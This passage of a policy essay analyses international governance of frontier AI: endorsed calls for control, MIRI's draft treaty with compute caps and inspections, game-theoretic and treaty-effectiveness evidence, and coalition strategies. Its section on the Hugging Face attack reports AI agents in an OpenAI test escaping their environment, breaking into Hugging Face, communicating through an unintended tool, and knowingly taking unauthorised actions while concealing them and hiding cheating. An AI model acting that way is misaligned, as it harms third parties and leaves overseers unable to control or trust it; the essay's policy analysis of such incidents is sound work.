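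The third appeal, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", came from the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, in September 2026. Early endorsers included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, according to Hindustan Times. The call envisages a UN institution that could also bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, but it does not define those thresholds.

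More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This would work much like the EU's rules, and the countries could start without Washington or Beijing. India, one of the largest of those markets, had not endorsed the call, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

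CeSIA has meanwhile criticised the Paris Call for lacking teeth, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported.

### A treaty to stop larger training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt at a full treaty text, and proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

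Draft agreements for frontier AI limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small run | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| Medium run | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
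| Large run | More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10<sup>23</sup> | Prohibited |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the EU still lets companies train above its threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would have been illegal. Companies could keep running their existing models.

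Suppose a Brazilian company plans a medium-sized training run. It must first give an international technical body all its code and training data and an estimate of the number of operations the run will use. It may use only methods on an approved list. One inspector from the United States and one from China then visit the data centre, and the company cannot start until both approve in writing. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the technical body can order a pause. The body can also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

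The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Some of this research would be prohibited, and governments could not fund, teach or publish it.

Countries would have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor, so that training stays visible. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much computing power, but many universities and medium-sized companies might.

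### Two governments in charge

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could also amend the treaty for every party by itself, whereas an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention needs every party's acceptance. Other parties, such as Brazil, could suggest changes but could not block one that the United States and China had agreed on.

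A government that receives credible information about a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the host has to open the site within 24 hours. China and the United States could therefore each block a challenge inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and giving them everything the technical body learns.

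If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take "Protective Actions", from sabotaging computers to bombing a data centre. The party doesn't need the Council's prior approval, but the Council reviews the action afterwards. Parties can also take these actions against countries that never joined.

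Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft. Each of the two leading powers can veto a finding against itself, so the ultimate sanction against either is an attack by the other, and both have nuclear weapons. To justify attacks on non-parties, the drafters invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. A country outside the treaty has also not promised to refrain from retaliating. The drafters reply that states already act this way, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and that explicit rules would make abuse less likely.

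A party can leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Which countries could bring it into force?

Several deadlines in the MIRI draft are counted from the date it enters into force, but no article sets a condition for entry into force. A clause like the Montreal Protocol's, but weighted by computing power, could set one.

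According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has a share of about 75 per cent in the largest known clusters, China about 15 per cent and all other countries together about 10 per cent. If a treaty takes effect only when the countries that ratify it together hold at least *T* per cent, any country with more than 100 − *T* per cent can block it by not ratifying.

| Required share | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? |
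|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | Yes, if China and all others ratify | Yes |
| 67% | No | Yes, the United States has enough by itself |
| 85% | No | Yes, if the United States and all others ratify |
| 90% | No | No, but the two together have enough |
| 95% | No | No, and countries with half of the remaining computing power must also ratify |

A threshold of 25 per cent or less would be of little use, because the treaty could start with three quarters of the computing power outside it. A threshold between 85 and 90 per cent would require both powers to join, but nobody else. That suits the MIRI draft, which requires inspectors from both for medium training runs.

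The margin is narrow, however. Suppose the clause requires 88 per cent and uses each year's latest figures. If American companies built enough data centres to reduce China's share to 11 per cent, the United States and the other countries would together have 89 per cent, and China would lose its veto even if it had closed none of its own data centres.

Hidden computers would change the result too. If China had undeclared clusters equal to a tenth of the known total, its real share would be about 23 per cent, and other countries could meet a threshold of at most 77 per cent without it, down from 85. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Norway counts as American or Norwegian. Naming the United States and China in the clause would be simpler, but each might then ask for concessions in return for ratifying.

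### Would restraint suit both powers?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether this is true depends on how much each government values winning the race.

In an example with invented values, each government gives mutual restraint 4 points, racing alone 3, a race between both 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half, so each government needs reasonable confidence that the other will hold back.

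Now suppose that racing while the other side holds back is worth 5 points. Racing is then worth 4*p* + 1, which is always more than the 4*p* that restraint is worth, so even perfect inspections would not make restraint attractive by themselves. Trump's talk of winning the race suggests he sees it this way. A treaty would then need penalties or rewards large enough to change these values, or the president would have to conclude that winning could destroy the winner too.

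Martin and Kelly's own model, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), covers the deployment of frontier models as well as their development. They argue that verification, reporting and independent audits could support limits on both. These checks matter because even a government that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome may race if it cannot check what the other side is doing.

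### What inspectors could check

The largest data centres are hard to hide, but smaller ones could escape detection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The times in the last column are extrapolated from that figure, assuming that larger clusters work equally efficiently.

| H100 chips, or equivalent | How easily governments could find them | Time to reach the banned level |
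|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably quite easily | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | About 4 months |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which governments might miss, could break the limit in less than two weeks. But the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, giving whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to notice.

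New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to print them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave a small number of factories. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. For now they would have to be on site, because owners could probably defeat remote monitoring. The drafters expect secure monitoring built into the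 chips to take another two to five years to develop.

It is much harder to tell whether someone is using a finished model for forbidden research. In August 2025 the drafters thought this could wait, because existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much. Less than a year later, the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories wrote that leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, according to The Decoder. If those companies are right, inspectors would also have to monitor what models do after training, and the drafters admit they don't know how difficult that would be.

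Research by people is difficult to check too. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview many of them or place auditors in their workplaces, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

A fixed limit on operations loses its effect as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years the factor is 81, so a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, only slightly above the ban's threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of progress at once.

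The draft would restrict research to protect its limits on computing, and would allow those limits to be changed quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. Allowing quick changes is sensible, and most treaties have nothing like it. The research ban is less reassuring, because inspectors can check it much less well than the computing limits, which they can check only partly.

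Another objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers to track researchers and control computers. The drafters accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, and that narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse. This answer is reasonable if superintelligence is near and controllable enough for someone to use. It is much less reassuring for countries outside the Council, which would have to trust two governments with the rules, the budget and the right to decide who joins them.

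The treaty would also delay useful technology, possibly for decades. The drafters acknowledge this and add that the United States would give up its lead. People could keep using today's models, and researchers could continue developing specialised systems for drug discovery or climate modelling. But a general-purpose model that would have found a treatment sooner might never be built, and patients would be harmed by the delay.

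The case for accepting the treaty's drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has little reason to accept the treaty, though they might still want some of its early steps.

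Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement, so they outline gradual steps toward it. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Scher and colleagues also recommend emergency hotlines, similar to the incident channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up.

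## Which conditions turn discussion into agreed rules

The MIRI drafters started from the agreement they wanted and worked back to what governments might do first. Past talks are another guide, because some produced binding rules and others did not. The table compares eleven cases on eight conditions that might explain the difference. "Yes" under "No veto" means that no single state could block adoption.

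| Case | Mandate names a binding text and a date | No veto | Holders of the technology agree | Precise object | Verification | Cost to staying out | Someone holds the pen | Shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force, 1989 |
| Landmines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Part | No | Yes | No | In force, 1999 |
| High seas | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | No | Yes | No | In force, 2026 |
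| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Law in 27 countries |
| Council of Europe convention | Part | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | No | Adopted, not in force |
| Biological weapons | Part | No | No | No | Part | No | Yes | No | Talks collapsed, 2001 |
| Autonomous weapons | Part | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes | Part | Two more years of drafting |
| G7 code | No | No | Part | No | No | No | Yes | No | Voluntary code |
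| AI summits and Paris Call | No | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Declarations and promises |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Yes | No | Reports and discussion |
| US–China talks | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Part | Dialogue and a planned channel |

"Part" ranges from a mandate without a deadline to a treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, and a reader could reasonably change several entries. Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions statistically, but a single treaty that succeeded without a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary.

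### Mandates and vetoes

A mandate to write a legal text seems necessary for a treaty, almost by definition, but it does not guarantee one. Every treaty in the table began with a decision to write such a text, though for the landmine ban that decision was one foreign minister's invitation. In March 1985 the ozone negotiators had a group of chemicals to control, a protocol to write and a target year, which they met. The biological weapons negotiators also had a mandate that pointed to a binding instrument, but after six years of drafting they had not agreed on one. A target date is helpful but not necessary, since the high seas negotiators finished without a fixed deadline, though they took eight years.

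The landmine conference also shows the value of a decision rule that one state cannot block, since the conference could refuse the exceptions that the United States wanted. But governments can work by consensus even when the rules do not require it. The General Assembly could have created the UN's Dialogue on AI by majority vote, yet the negotiators weakened the text until nobody objected.

Consensus sometimes produces law, as it did in 1995 when the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its protocol on blinding lasers. Being able to outvote an objector is therefore generally helpful but not always necessary. It becomes close to necessary when a determined opponent takes part in the negotiations, as the delegates working on autonomous weapons found in November 2026.

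### The states that hold the technology

AI100, a Stanford University project that assesses AI's influence on society, published its first general report in five years on 10 November 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the report concluded that international talks on AI safety had made no progress, that the declarations had no legal force and no effect on norms, and that rules would be possible only if the United States and China cooperated. It also criticised both countries for treating AI as a competition they have to win.

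Binding rules can be made without the consent of the countries that hold the technology. American developers already have duties under the EU's AI Act, which did not need their government's approval, and the landmine ban entered into force without the United States, Russia or China. But rules that limit what most frontier developers build worldwide would probably need that consent. The ozone agreement had it, because the main producers and consumers of CFCs negotiated the limits and then accepted them.

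Whether a government agrees to a text also depends on what the text contains. The United States did not sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, but Vice-President Vance said there that his government wanted partnerships with the countries attending and frameworks that encourage AI instead of stifling it, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The administration might therefore join an agreement on shared test methods or incident reports but refuse one that slows its companies down.

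### Definitions, inspections and drafters

Things that can be defined precisely are easier to limit. The Montreal Protocol listed the chemicals it controlled by name and weighted each by how much it could deplete ozone. Autonomous weapons are harder to limit because, as A News put it, they are defined by what they do and not by how they look. Two drones can be identical except that the software in one requires a person to approve the strike. Frontier AI is in between, because officials can count the computing operations used to train a model but can't count its dangerous abilities.

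The high seas treaty became law even though it covers four broad subjects. A precisely defined subject seems necessary for agreeing on a numerical limit, but only helpful for agreeing on other duties.

Past agreements have depended on verification less than its place in the debate suggests. The landmine ban, for example, relies mostly on the parties' own reports. The biological weapons protocol better fits the idea that states won't accept a treaty they can't check, because the United States refused it largely on the claim that inspections would not find weapons. The difference is probably how much a country could gain by cheating. Hiding a few thousand mines brings a small advantage, whereas secretly training a much better model might bring a very large one. States can therefore agree without verification, but two rivals who believe they are in a race would probably insist on it.

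Having a chair, secretariat or friendly government draft the text helps mostly when the decision rule keeps a single objector from changing it. Having a drafter explains little by itself, because nearly every case in the table had one. Austria's draft became the mine ban treaty, but Tibor Tóth's compromise text on biological weapons was never adopted, and other delegations diluted the Dutch chair's work on autonomous weapons. The experts who wrote the EU's code could keep a sentence that a company disliked, but a chair in a consensus forum can keep only what every government will tolerate.

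### The attack on Hugging Face

People who despair of AI diplomacy sometimes expect a disaster to change governments' minds. An incident that became public in July 2026 partly tested this expectation. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that OpenAI had not intended for communication. Some of the agents hid their attempts to cheat in the test.

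OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded that independent researchers be given the full records and challenged OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing resources to help defend his company's users. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, also reports that security analysts had a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had not fully isolated the test environment.

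Several international bodies then responded to incidents of this kind directly:

- The UN's scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the attack. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026) covered it on 21 September.
- Two days later Delangue told the UN Security Council that open-source AI had helped his team fight off the agents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*.
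- UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, as Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026) reported.
- The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their escaped agents.

The panel's brief is the most substantial of these. Infobae's *El ataque realizado con agentes de IA de OpenAI a Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the brief's finding that the agents identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, carried them out anyway and tried to conceal them. The panel did not take this as a sign of consciousness or emotion. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that a real system had now met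 all three conditions. The brief should feed into the second UN Dialogue in May 2027.

The attack is less closely connected to the year's two best-known diplomatic results. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September, but Beijing had confirmed the wider dialogue in May, before the attack became public. The Paris meeting of 9 November continued contacts from the G7 summit in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Still, the attack probably influenced the subject matter. The Paris Call, which both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, includes a promise to warn of possible losses of control.

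The incidents gave diplomats a real example to cite and may have moved incident reporting up the agenda, but they have not yet produced a new binding duty. The Commission could demand answers because the AI Act was already in force, while UNCTAD could only call for rules. It is still early, however. In the closest comparison, the ozone hole, 28 months passed between the British scientists' report and the Montreal Protocol. Fewer than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face became public.

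A shock can also weaken support for restraint, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded five European countries to leave the landmine ban. Reports of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East made the Geneva talks more urgent, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding rules. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in autumn 2001 did not save the biological weapons talks, which the United States proposed ending that December. Countries agreed on the high seas treaty without a shock. A shock helps when it makes restraint look safer than competition, and it helps most if a body with a mandate or legal powers already exists.

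### Why only five of ten states stay in

The remaining condition, that states lose something by staying out, has the best-developed theory. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) examines which treaties can survive without an outside authority to enforce them. In such a "self-enforcing" treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simple example with ten identical states, each state that cooperates loses 4 units of benefit and gives 1 unit to every state, including itself. A state cooperating alone would lose 4 and gain 1, so none does. If all ten cooperate, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6.

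States first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then decide together whether to cooperate. With four members, each would give up 4 and receive 4, so they would have no reason to start. With five, each would gain 1. If any of the five left, the other four would have no reason to continue, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

The treaty does not need a sixth party to join. Outside the treaty, that party receives 5 from the others' cooperation and gives up nothing. If it joined, it would receive 6 but give up 4, keeping only 2.

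| Members | What each member keeps | What a member would get by leaving | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0, because the other four stop | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | No |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | No |

The number of members that stay in the treaty is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here the cost is 4 and the benefit is 1, so five stay in. Together the five members gain 5 and the five outsiders gain 25. The total of 30 is half of the 60 that all ten could have had.

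Raising the cost of cooperation to 9 makes a treaty of ten stable, because nine members would only break even if the tenth left. But each state then gains only 1, and the total gain falls to 10. Barrett's most pessimistic result is that, in his model, all the states will stay in a treaty only when full cooperation would gain them little.

### How a penalty holds all ten

The ten could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left, but nobody would believe them, because the remaining nine would each keep 5 by continuing and nothing by stopping.

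Repeating the game does not solve this. Barrett considers a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a state that defected makes amends by cooperating for a round while the others do not. With ten states, each of the nine punishers would receive 1 in that round, compared with 6 for forgiving the defector immediately. They would rather forgive, so a state thinking of defecting has little reason to fear punishment. With five states, punishing and forgiving are both worth 1, so the threat is believable.

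A separate penalty can keep all ten members in the group. A member that leaves alone gets 9 instead of 6, but a penalty of 3.5 would reduce that to 5.5, making it better off staying. Any penalty above 3, the gain from leaving, is enough, provided the other nine would really impose it.

Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders, and notes that the Kyoto climate agreement had no similar mechanism. He also thinks the ozone problem was unusually favourable to agreement, because industrial countries stood to gain so much from a ban that each would have wanted one even if it had to act alone. They still had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members.

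The landmine and high seas treaties are the exceptions, since they took effect without any comparable penalty for staying out. A treaty can therefore exist without such a penalty, but one looks close to necessary for nearly universal membership when outsiders can profit from members' restraint.

The theory also separates joining a treaty from complying with it, two problems that discussions of AI tend to mix. Some legal scholars hold that states mostly keep their treaty promises and seldom need sanctions. Critics reply that states keep them because they promise so little. Barrett accepts the scholars' point and assumes that every member complies perfectly, yet only five of the ten states join. If that is right, catching every cheating member would not bring in a country that never signed.

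Barrett's model treats states as identical, but the states developing frontier AI are far from it. The United States and China have most of the computing power, so a treaty between them could achieve more than one among a hundred other states. In the repeated version of Barrett's game, two states can always sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future, because either can punish the other in the next round. But a government that believes the AI race will have a permanent winner does not expect another round, so the threat of punishment does not deter it.

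It is also hard to imagine a penalty big enough to influence the United States. Other countries cannot cut off its access to computing power, because it has most of the supply. They could close their markets to its companies, as the EU can, but their own citizens would then lose access to the models.

### What treaties have achieved

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, examined whether treaties in all fields work, which matters to a government deciding whether one is worth the trouble. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, converted the results to a common scale and pooled the 82 higher-quality studies. The team had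 published its plan beforehand in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, including the comparisons by subject and type of enforcement, which makes it less likely that they picked the comparisons to suit the results.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the main post-war trade agreement with less child labour, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more.

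Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Larger negotiating forums tended to produce weaker treaties, though the evidence was only suggestive. Treaties' effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller after ratification and absent after entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations may influence governments more than the later legal steps. Another explanation is that governments change their laws before ratifying, so little is left to change afterwards.

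These findings are discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and recommendations, but more encouraging for rules that work through market access.

But this evidence calls for caution because states choose which treaties to join. A treaty can look effective because only states that were going to comply anyway have joined it, or harmful if repressive governments join for the prestige. Statisticians can correct for this selection, but they disagree about how. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins accepted that selection was a real problem, rejected a critic's way of estimating it, and argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them. The same problem affects the result on enforcement, since governments may accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply.

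Individual results can also be fragile. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* identifies only one earlier quantitative study of that convention's adoption, which found weakly significant benefits for measles vaccination. It also notes that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. The common scale used by Hoffman and colleagues measures how far a result is from zero relative to its uncertainty, so a large study can score higher than a small one even if it found a smaller effect. A treaty that almost every country joins is hard to evaluate because few countries remain for comparison.

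The review is good evidence that signing a treaty is not enough to make it work. It is weaker evidence that a particular AI treaty would fail, and weaker still if that treaty includes penalties.

### Negotiate now, set standards or form a coalition?

People who want an AI treaty now often have the World Health Organization's tobacco convention in mind. According to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a treaty can supplement voluntary action with binding duties, a governing body, a permanent secretariat and the option of later protocols. The convention's parties adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. Uruguay also relied on the convention to defend a tobacco measure before a tribunal. A treaty on AI might similarly help a small country defend strict tests it wanted to impose on a foreign developer.

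*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes a weakest-link argument about companies that sell made-to-order genetic material, where one unregulated supplier can become a safe haven for dangerous customers. Similarly, a single country that let developers release dangerous AI models could undo the precautions of all the others, because people can copy a model across borders.

The tobacco article also warns that negotiations may fail or produce a useless treaty, and that they cost a great deal long before they bring any benefit. The biosecurity article calls treaties the strongest tool but expects consensus on new obligations to be difficult in the present political climate. It therefore proposes clarifying duties that states already have under the Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540. Frontier AI has no widely ratified treaty that governments could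 reinterpret in this way. Failed talks can also delay later ones. After the 2001 talks collapsed, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention took more than twenty years to return to verification.

Starting with voluntary standards avoids that risk and lets governments revise the rules as models change. The best evidence for this route is the EU's code of practice, whose first draft drew on the Seoul commitments and the G7 code. The usual objection is that voluntary standards often stay voluntary. For example, the World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad asks governments to change their policies but does not oblige them to. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews in four high-income countries. Eleven months after the code was adopted, most informants said it had led to no significant changes in policy or regulation,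 and after four years most still said so.

That comparison is a little unfair to the AI commitments, since twelve companies published safety frameworks after Seoul. The same study draws on earlier work by Hoffman and Røttingen on what makes global health agreements effective. They looked for incentives that match the participants' own interests, institutions that promote compliance, and organised groups with the resources to press for it. AI has plenty of campaigners, but the Seoul text gave companies little incentive to restrain themselves and created no institution to check on them. The EU's code has both because it rests on a law. Standards are worth writing early, but the European example suggests that backing from a legislature matters more than time.

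The remaining strategy is for willing states to go first. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes an earlier prediction by Barrett that environmental agreements would either include many countries and require little of them, or require a lot and include few. The AI cases fit this fairly well so far. More than eighty governments back the mild New Delhi Declaration, while 27 are under the EU's demanding rules. InfoCom reports that after the autonomous weapons talks, some observers and former military officers said states should be ready to consider a process outside the consensus forum.

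Supporters hope that other states will follow the first members, and *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* offers some evidence that they might. In its statistical model of ratifications, one state's decision can make others more likely to ratify, sometimes even a different treaty, but it can also make them less likely to. Barrett's theory would predict this second effect, since a state that already enjoys a treaty's benefits from outside has less reason to contribute.

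The countries with the leading developers may not join a coalition. Unlike the landmine coalition, an AI coalition has to get companies in other countries to follow its rules, and its only means of doing so is access to its market. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the coalition's countries will probably accept tests that cost it 1 per cent of revenue. If it earns half a per cent there, it will probably leave that market. Because the coalition's influence depends on the size of its market, India's absence from the Finnish and Norwegian call matters more than the number of leaders who have endorsed it.

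For now, a coalition with a large market looks like the most practical of the three options, because it needs neither the US government's consent nor the companies' goodwill. Its members could still pursue standards and a wider treaty by borrowing test methods from the AI institutes and leaving their agreement open for others to join. But they would have little leverage over a model that a company in California builds, uses internally and never offers for sale abroad.
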